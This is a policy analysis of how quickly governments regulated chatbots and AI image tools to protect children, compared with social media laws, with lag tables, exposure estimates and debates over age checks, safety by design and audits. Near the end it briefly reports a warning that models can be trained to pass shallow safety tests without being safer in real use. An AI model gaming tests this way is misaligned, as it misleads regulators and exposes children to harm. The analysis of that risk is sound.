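Reports kept rising while lawmakers acted, but most of the new rules are too recent for the figures to show whether they work. The latest IWF count stops at the end of June 2026, when the American removal duty had applied for only six weeks and the EU ban had not begun. The figures do show that Britain's much older ban on the images didn't stop people from making more of them.

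Better information would make the new laws easier to judge and enforce. By the end of 2025, NCMEC had identified more than 158,000 AI-generated images and videos in the reports it received, while companies had labelled only about 11,000. In 2025, more than half of the reports from xAI and from Character.AI's developer lacked enough detail to show where the offence took place. NCMEC says that xAI's reports improved in early 2026.

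Many tools are also beyond the reach of the countries that ban them. The nudification site that Ofcom fined £55,000 has paid the fine and blocked British users, but blocking users in one country doesn't stop people elsewhere from using a site. Some people run image models on their own computers, which leaves regulators no company to fine. Regulators may have more success with the businesses that bring customers to these tools. The IWF found that members of the public had reached illegal AI companion sites through advertisements on mainstream social media platforms, which are subject to British, American and EU law.

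The table gives the lags in years up to early December 2026, counted from August 2022, when the image generator Stable Diffusion became publicly available. For the EU, enactment means the date the amendment entered into force.

| | US removal duty | EU nudification ban |
|---|---|---|
| Legislative lag | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| Commencement lag | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Enforcement lag so far | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Regulatory lag so far | 4.3 | 4.3 |

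## How the delays compare and what shortened them

The American removal duty and the EU's nudification ban both became law within four years of the first popular image generator. Comparable laws for social media took between 14 and 21 years, and the US Congress still hasn't passed a duty of care. Governments are writing rules for generative AI much sooner, but they have barely begun to enforce them.

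### Nine cases in one table

Four of the nine cases have two rows because they involve two laws or two kinds of service. The first seven rows cover social media and video, and the last six cover generative AI. All lags are in years. A plus sign means the lag had not ended by early December 2026, or by early October for social media under the Online Safety Act.

| Rule and service | Launch | Enacted | Duties applied | First penalty or order | Legislative lag | Commencement lag | Enforcement lag | Total |
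|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPPA, YouTube | May 2005 | Before launch | Before launch | Sep 2019 | 0 | 0 | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| US federal duty of care (KOSA), Facebook | Feb 2004 | Not enacted | – | – | 22.8+ | – | – | 22.8+ |
| US state consumer law, Facebook | Feb 2004 | Before launch | Before launch | Mar 2026 | 0 | 0 | 22.1 | 22.1 |
| British data protection law and Children's Code, social media | Feb 2004 | May 2018 | May 2018 | Apr 2023 | 14.3 | 0.0 | 4.9 | 19.2 |
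| Online Safety Act, social media | Feb 2004 | Oct 2023 | Mar 2025 | None | 19.7 | 1.4 | 1.6+ | 22.7+ |
| Digital Services Act, social media | Feb 2004 | Oct 2022 | Aug 2023 | Aug 2024 | 18.7 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 20.5 |
| Australian age limit, social media | Feb 2004 | Nov 2024 | Dec 2025 | None | 20.8 | 1.0 | 1.0+ | 22.8+ |
| GDPR in Italy, ChatGPT | Nov 2022 | Before launch | Before launch | Mar 2023 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
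| Online Safety Act, standalone chatbots | Nov 2022 | Not enacted | – | – | 4.0+ | – | – | 4.0+ |
| Australian codes, companion chatbots | Sep 2022 | Sep 2025 | Mar 2026 | None | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.7+ | 4.2+ |
| California's SB 243, companion chatbots | Sep 2022 | Oct 2025 | Jan 2026 | None | 3.1 | 0.2 | 0.9+ | 4.2+ |
| US removal duty, AI images | Aug 2022 | May 2025 | May 2026 | None | 2.7 | 1.0 | 0.6+ | 4.3+ |
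| EU nudification ban, AI images | Aug 2022 | Jul 2026 | Dec 2026 | None | 3.9 | 0.4 | 0.0+ | 4.3+ |

Two of the end dates are debatable. The Children's Code row ends with a fine on TikTok for conduct before the Code applied. Counting only later conduct would extend the total to 22 years. The Digital Services Act row ends when the European Commission made TikTok's withdrawal of its rewards scheme binding. That decision meets the definition of a binding order, but it did not affect TikTok's main app.

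The Commission has moved much more slowly on the main apps. It opened its TikTok case on 19 February 2024 (Matheson, *EU Commission finds platform’s ‘addictive design’ breaches DSA*, 2026) and issued its preliminary finding on addictive design on 6 February 2026 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). If only a decision on a platform's core design counts, the enforcement lag under the Digital Services Act is 3.3 years so far.

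### Faster laws, few penalties

Nearly all of the improvement came from a shorter legislative lag. Governments that needed a new rule for generative AI took 2.7 to 3.9 years to make one, except Britain, which hasn't finished. Commencement lags were short for both technologies.

However, comparing three years with twenty exaggerates how much faster the newer laws came. ChatGPT is four years old, so no chatbot law can have taken longer than that, and governments that will take longer aren't counted yet. Comparing the two technologies at the same age is fairer. When Facebook turned four, in February 2008, the only laws in the table that applied to it were older than Facebook. Australia's law against bullying posts came seven years later, in 2015. At about the same age, generative AI is subject to four new sets of rules in the table, and several more in other American states.

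Enforcement could be as slow for generative AI as it was for earlier platforms. Among the generative AI rows, only Italy's order has ended the lag, although New Mexico's order on Meta's chatbots might also count. Having a law in place does not guarantee prompt enforcement. YouTube and Facebook were already under the relevant duties when they launched, but the first penalties took 14 and 22 years, respectively.

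### Launch, scandal and mass use

California legislators took about a year to respond to scandals at both Facebook and Character.AI. The state enacted its design code for children in September 2022, one year after newspapers began publishing Frances Haugen's documents and 18.6 years after Facebook's launch. It enacted SB 243 a year after Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over her son's death. The delay from launch to law was longer for Facebook because its scandal came 17.6 years after launch, compared with about two years for Character.AI.

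The comparison suggests that much of the reduction in delay came from learning about harm sooner. Chatbots leave families a written record, whereas the best evidence about Instagram became public only through a leak. However, one state and two scandals are too few to establish a general rule, and the design code borrowed heavily from a British text.

Official evidence hasn't always produced quick action. An Ofcom survey of 3,000 British children found that 41% of children left their privacy settings open, so anyone could see their profiles (The Media Leader, *Almost Half Of 8-17 Year Olds Use Social Networks*). *Massive UK study on social networking site use* (Vitak, 2008) dates the report to 2 April 2008, more than 13 years before the Children's Code, which requires private settings by default, took full effect.

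The measured delay also depends on which product's launch is used as the starting point. Among the children in that survey who had a profile, 63% used Bebo and 18% used Facebook, so starting with Facebook's launch understates the delay for social networks. Starting with ChatGPT or Character.AI likewise understates the delay for chatbots, since Replika launched in 2017.

### Exposure and how quickly children took up chatbots

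A short delay can still leave children heavily exposed if they take up a product quickly. Suppose use rises evenly to a share *p* of children over *R* years, and duties begin after *T* years, before the rise ends. Exposure before regulation is then:

$$X = \frac{pT^2}{2R}$$

If the share of children using a product rises steadily to 80% over three years, a three-year regulatory delay results in an average of 1.2 years of use per child. If the rise takes eight years, only 30% of children use the product after three years, and the same delay results in an average of 0.45 years. Regulators of the product that spreads more slowly could wait 4.9 years before average use reached 1.2 years per child.

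In Britain, chatbots have spread faster than social networks did. In the 2008 survey, 49% of 8- to 17-year-olds had a social network profile. By June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT's launch, 59% of 7- to 17-year-olds who were online had tried a generative AI tool, according to Ofcom figures quoted in *Are children the biggest users of generative AI in the UK?* (Carrigan, 2023). Ofcom's *Online Nation 2023 Report* (2023) found that the share was 79% among teenagers and 40% among 7- to 12-year-olds.

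Half of the online children had used Snapchat's My AI when it was only four months old. The chatbot could spread that quickly because Snapchat put it inside an app that many children already used. In LSE's *New report underlines how AI is already a major part of childhood* (2026), a teenager in Serbia described getting AI the same way, without needing to install anything.

Ofcom surveyed 2,004 children aged 8 to 17 in August and September 2026. Of those who used the internet, 81% had used a chatbot in the past six months, according to Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026). Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* gives the same figure for ages 11 to 17 only, so use among all children may be somewhat lower. It also reports that 35% of the children who use chatbots do so every day.

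Surveys between June 2023 and September 2026 don't show a steady rise. Internet Matters' *New report reveals how risky and unchecked AI chatbots are the new* put chatbot use at 64% of British children in 2025, while Ofcom's *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026) put use of AI at 56% of 8- to 17-year-olds in May 2026. The survey questions differed, and the 2023 figure includes anyone who had tried a tool once. A straight line from zero at ChatGPT's launch to 81% in September 2026 therefore gives a low estimate of exposure, and a line through 59% in June 2023 gives a high one.

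For the United States, Pew Research Center's *Social Media Use by Teens Over Time* shows social media use among online teenagers rising from 55% in 2006 to 65% in 2008 and 81% in 2012. By the end of that period, 95% of all teenagers were online, according to Pew's *Teens and Social Media Use*. ETCentric's *Pew Research* reports that about 64% of 13- to 17-year-olds used chatbots in Pew's 2025 survey. The table assumes that this share has not risen since.

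| User-years per child | Social media | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, roughly the first four years | 1.0 | 1.7 to 2.6 |
| United States, first four years | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Britain, until duties under the Online Safety Act | At least 9 | 3.3 to 4.2 |

American teenagers seem to have taken up chatbots no faster than social networks, which is surprising given how quickly ChatGPT gained users overall. The social media figure may be too low, since it assumes that no teenager used a social network before Facebook.

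The last row assumes that Britain's chatbot duties begin in late 2028 and that social media use stayed at 49% after 2008, a figure that is certainly too low. Rapid uptake matters less over a delay that long, because most of the exposure comes after nearly everyone who will use a product has started. At present rates, each further year of delay to Britain's chatbot duties adds about 0.8 user-years per child.

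These totals include both homework and companionship. In Ofcom's autumn survey, 53% of the children who used chatbots did so for schoolwork and only 9% for company or someone to talk to. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) found that 12% of American teenagers had sought emotional support or advice from a chatbot. If most of the risk comes from companionship, the number of children exposed to it is perhaps a tenth of the total, though a child who starts with homework may go on to discuss personal problems.

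### What each mechanism saved

The table compares each of six ways of acting faster with a slower alternative. The rows measure different periods, so the time saved shows whether each mechanism worked in its own setting but can't be used to rank the six.

| Mechanism | Faster case | Years | Slower case | Years | Apparent saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent powers under existing law | Italy, ChatGPT's launch to order | 0.3 | Other EU data authorities, launch to final decision | More than 3 | 3 or more |
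| Standing regulator with codes | Australia, Character.AI's launch to duties | 3.5 | Britain, launch to expected duties | About 6 | About 2.5 |
| Power to extend scope by regulation | Britain, announcement to expected regulations | 1.4 | Online Safety Act, first proposals to enactment | 6.0 | Up to 4.6 |
| State laws | New York, Character.AI's launch to duties | 3.1 | Congress, launch to date | 4.2+ | 1.1+ |
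| Litigation | States' complaint to Meta judgment | 2.8 | KOSA, introduction to date | 4.8+ | 2.0+ |
| Amending a bill already moving | EU nudification ban, Grok feature to law | 0.6 | EU directive on abuse images, proposal to latest known talks | 2.1+ | 1.5+ |

#### Urgent powers

Italy's emergency order against ChatGPT offers the best comparison, since authorities in Spain, Poland, France and Germany investigated the same chatbot under the same law. The Garante's emergency power made a fast order possible, but press attention probably explains when it used that power, as with Replika. The order's drawbacks were that every adult in Italy lost ChatGPT for four weeks and that children could easily pass the resulting age gate.

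Ofcom's equivalent is much slower. To get an interim court order against a service, Ofcom must show that the provider is probably breaking the law, and Griffiths wrote that this takes about as much evidence as a full order. He suggested that reasonable suspicion should be enough in urgent cases, and that any new power to act without a court should have appropriate limits.

#### A standing regulator with codes

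Britain also had a specialist regulator, so Australia's shorter delay came mostly from its broader statute. A standing regulator is still useful because somebody has to notice new products and reject weak draft codes. The drawback is that an unelected commissioner and industry associations decide what chatbots may tell children. The codes have also not yet led to a penalty against a major chatbot provider.

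#### A power to extend the law

The six years that the Online Safety Act took are too generous a benchmark for the British power to extend it, because the Act had to create a whole system of regulation. The EU changed its AI Act to ban nudification apps within seven months of the Grok incident. Britain will take about 16 months from announcing its chatbot plans to making regulations, even though Hanson and Levitt had identified the gap by 2 March (*Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, 2026). The power may save more time with the next product.

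Tech Policy Press' *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms* describes a drawback of the proposed powers, which is that ministers could amend any provision of the Act in relation to illegal AI-generated content. Lauro Fava, a technology lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *‘Tailored rules’ for AI chatbots ‘would add to Online Safety Act complexity’*, warned that special rules for chatbots would complicate a law that is already too prescriptive.

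A deadline might shorten delays more than the power itself. The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act, which became law in the same week, requires a progress report within three months and regulations within another 12. Ministers can take six more months only in exceptional circumstances, and must explain the extension to Parliament, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government commits to introducing social media restrictions for children* (2026). The government named the platforms covered by its under-16s ban that summer, while its chatbot consultation did not open until December. But the social media plans had a head start. Reed Smith's *UK government gains a faster route to regulation on online safety* (2026) dates their consultation to March, before the Act passed.

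#### State laws

American states have acted ahead of Congress. Their first chatbot laws took effect on time, perhaps because they were modest. California's more demanding design code for social media spent years in court. New York's new law against flattery and emotional appeals will be a better test of whether states can regulate quickly, because companies have more reason to fight it.

State laws also differ. In Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks*, Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI employee, said he worries about a patchwork of laws aimed at different risks. He would prefer federal transparency and audit requirements that cover children as part of a larger framework.

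#### Litigation

The states got binding changes from Meta less than three years after suing it, while KOSA's sponsors have waited almost five years for a law. That count starts at the complaint, so it leaves out the much longer wait for evidence. Meta may also have settled partly because it had already lost two trials that year. Families' chatbot suits settled even faster, but a family usually can't sue until a child has been hurt.

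Settlements can also keep new evidence from coming out. Meta settled a case in May 2026, three weeks before trial, and Claims Journal (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg and other executives would no longer have to testify as a result. Settlements are also limited to terms both sides will accept. TechSpot notes that the deal with the states leaves Meta's algorithmic recommendations on by default and its targeted advertising to teenagers largely unchanged.

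#### Bills already moving

Amending a must-pass bill saves time if lawmakers already agree, as they did in the EU about nudification apps, but it didn't help the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The EU case also had an unusually clear downside, because the same amendment postponed the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems.

### How much alarm over social media explains

Perhaps governments moved faster mainly because social media had frightened them, and these mechanisms mattered little. The Associated Press' *A Reckoning on Social Media Addiction Came Late for Many Kids* (2026) suggests that scrutiny of social media may also have motivated AI companies to act sooner. OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers about four years after launching the chatbot, while Instagram had no teen accounts until 2024, 12 years after Meta agreed to buy it.

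The alarm almost certainly helped legislators too. Britain dealt with chatbots and children's social media data in amendments to the same bill, as Lewis Silkin notes, and the American KIDS Act also combines the two subjects. Transformer cites polling in which 90% of Americans wanted Congress to prioritize protecting children from AI over the industry's growth. Without the experience of social media, so many states probably would not have passed companion chatbot laws within three or four years.

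Alarm alone doesn't explain the differences between governments, however, and much of the variation must come from their legal powers and officials' willingness to use them. Britain was at least as worried about social media as Australia, yet its chatbot duties will probably start more than two years later. Italy issued an order in four months, while other authorities with the same law took years. In the United States, the same public concern led to state laws in New York and California but no federal law.

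Attention to social media has sometimes slowed AI regulation. Australia's new age limit helped delay the drafting of the codes that cover chatbots, and Congress has tied its chatbot bills to the dispute over KOSA.

Alarm over social media explains the laws on sexual images less well, because older institutions and the Grok scandal also helped bring them about. The simplest reading is that social media made legislators more ready to act on AI in general, while each country's law determined how soon they could.

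### Whether social media is a good guide to AI

Borrowing rules from social media assumes that chatbots harm children in similar ways. Rules such as age checks and overnight limits transfer easily, but rules about like counts or strangers do not, since a private chat has neither. Ofcom's paper *Artificial Intimacy*, which Children of the Digital Age discusses, attributes part of the danger to how a conversation develops over time. A child could come to depend on a chatbot even if none of its replies broke a content rule.

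#### Age checks and bans

Ambrose objects that legislators are copying age checks and bans from social media, although these policies were flawed there too, and that they often treat general assistants as companions. Ambrose proposes instead that operating systems offer an optional "child flag" that parents set once on a device. Sites and apps with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block children whose devices have it. Adults would not need to go through an identity check. As an example of the risk of such checks, the Cato Institute cites a breach at Discord that exposed about 70,000 identity documents collected for British age checks.

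In *AI & Child Safety*, Leicht argues that age limits "really work nowhere". He expects children to get around them, and he thinks the limits let developers blame a child or parent when something goes wrong. Evidence from Australia partly supports his view, since most children stayed on social media, but many had never faced an age check.

Ofcom figures reported in PocketGamer.biz's *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks* show that the share of 8- to 17-year-olds on popular services who had been asked to prove their age rose from 41% to 51% after Britain's child safety duties began. Only 5% said they had bypassed a check. Some children will not admit to this, and being asked for proof of age doesn't mean a child was kept out. But the figures also suggest that companies' failure to check ages is at least as big a problem as children bypassing the checks.

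Ambrose is right to ask for evidence before governments extend these rules to chatbots, but the alternatives need evidence too. For example, a child flag can protect a child only if a parent turns it on, and few parents use the controls that apps already offer.

#### Safety by design

Sonia Livingstone, a professor of social psychology at the London School of Economics, favors regulating how companies develop products instead of waiting for particular harms. She told Transformer that safety by design deals better with risks nobody has thought of yet. It would also protect teenagers who pass as adults, and adults themselves, who are vulnerable to flattery from chatbots too.

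Opponents reply that a general duty to design safely is too vague for a company to follow and could lead it to block useful answers. The Cato Institute gives the example that telling a child how many calories to eat might help one child start healthy habits but harm another who is recovering from an eating disorder. The problem is serious for chatbots because their design is hard to separate from their answers.

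Britain's duty of care missed standalone chatbots, so a law needs a broad definition of services as well as a flexible duty. The duty has not visibly reduced harm so far, but it is too soon to judge. In November and December 2025, only four or five months after the child safety duties began, Ofcom found that nearly three-quarters of 11- to 17-year-olds had seen harmful content online, little changed from before the rules.

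Requiring testing before release would make Livingstone's approach more concrete. Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media compares chatbots to car seats, which manufacturers have to test before selling them. Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025) makes a similar comparison with medicine, where new drugs take about nine years to reach the market and devices about seven. Under such a rule, children would not be exposed to products before they were regulated. But if testing took as long as it does in medicine, the rule would also keep useful products from children for years, so the case for it is much stronger for AI companions than for homework tools.

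#### External audits

In *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, Belli (2026) draws on his experience at Twitter, where he co-founded a machine learning ethics team, to argue that chatbots need outside auditors and early privacy rules because companies can withdraw voluntary access at any time. Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers in 2021, and Meta closed its research tool CrowdTangle in 2024. In Belli's view, the AI Act and California's main AI safety law still depend mostly on companies assessing themselves. He prefers the approach of European food law, which defines what is safe and has public authorities take samples.

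Unlike a contaminant in food, unhealthy attachment to a chatbot has no agreed measure. Leicht warns that developers can train a model to pass a shallow test without making it safer in ordinary use. He also warns that the organisations that test AI are still too small and poorly equipped. Setting a fixed standard too early could therefore reward companies for the wrong things.

That is a good reason to keep revising the tests, but not to leave them to the companies. The Youth AI Safety Institute could find faults in ChatGPT's protections with its own test accounts, but it couldn't learn how many real children had encountered those faults. Belli points out that researchers can collect at least some public social media content, whereas only the user and the company see a chatbot conversation. Without a legal right to the company's data, outsiders have to ask families to donate their children's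 chats.
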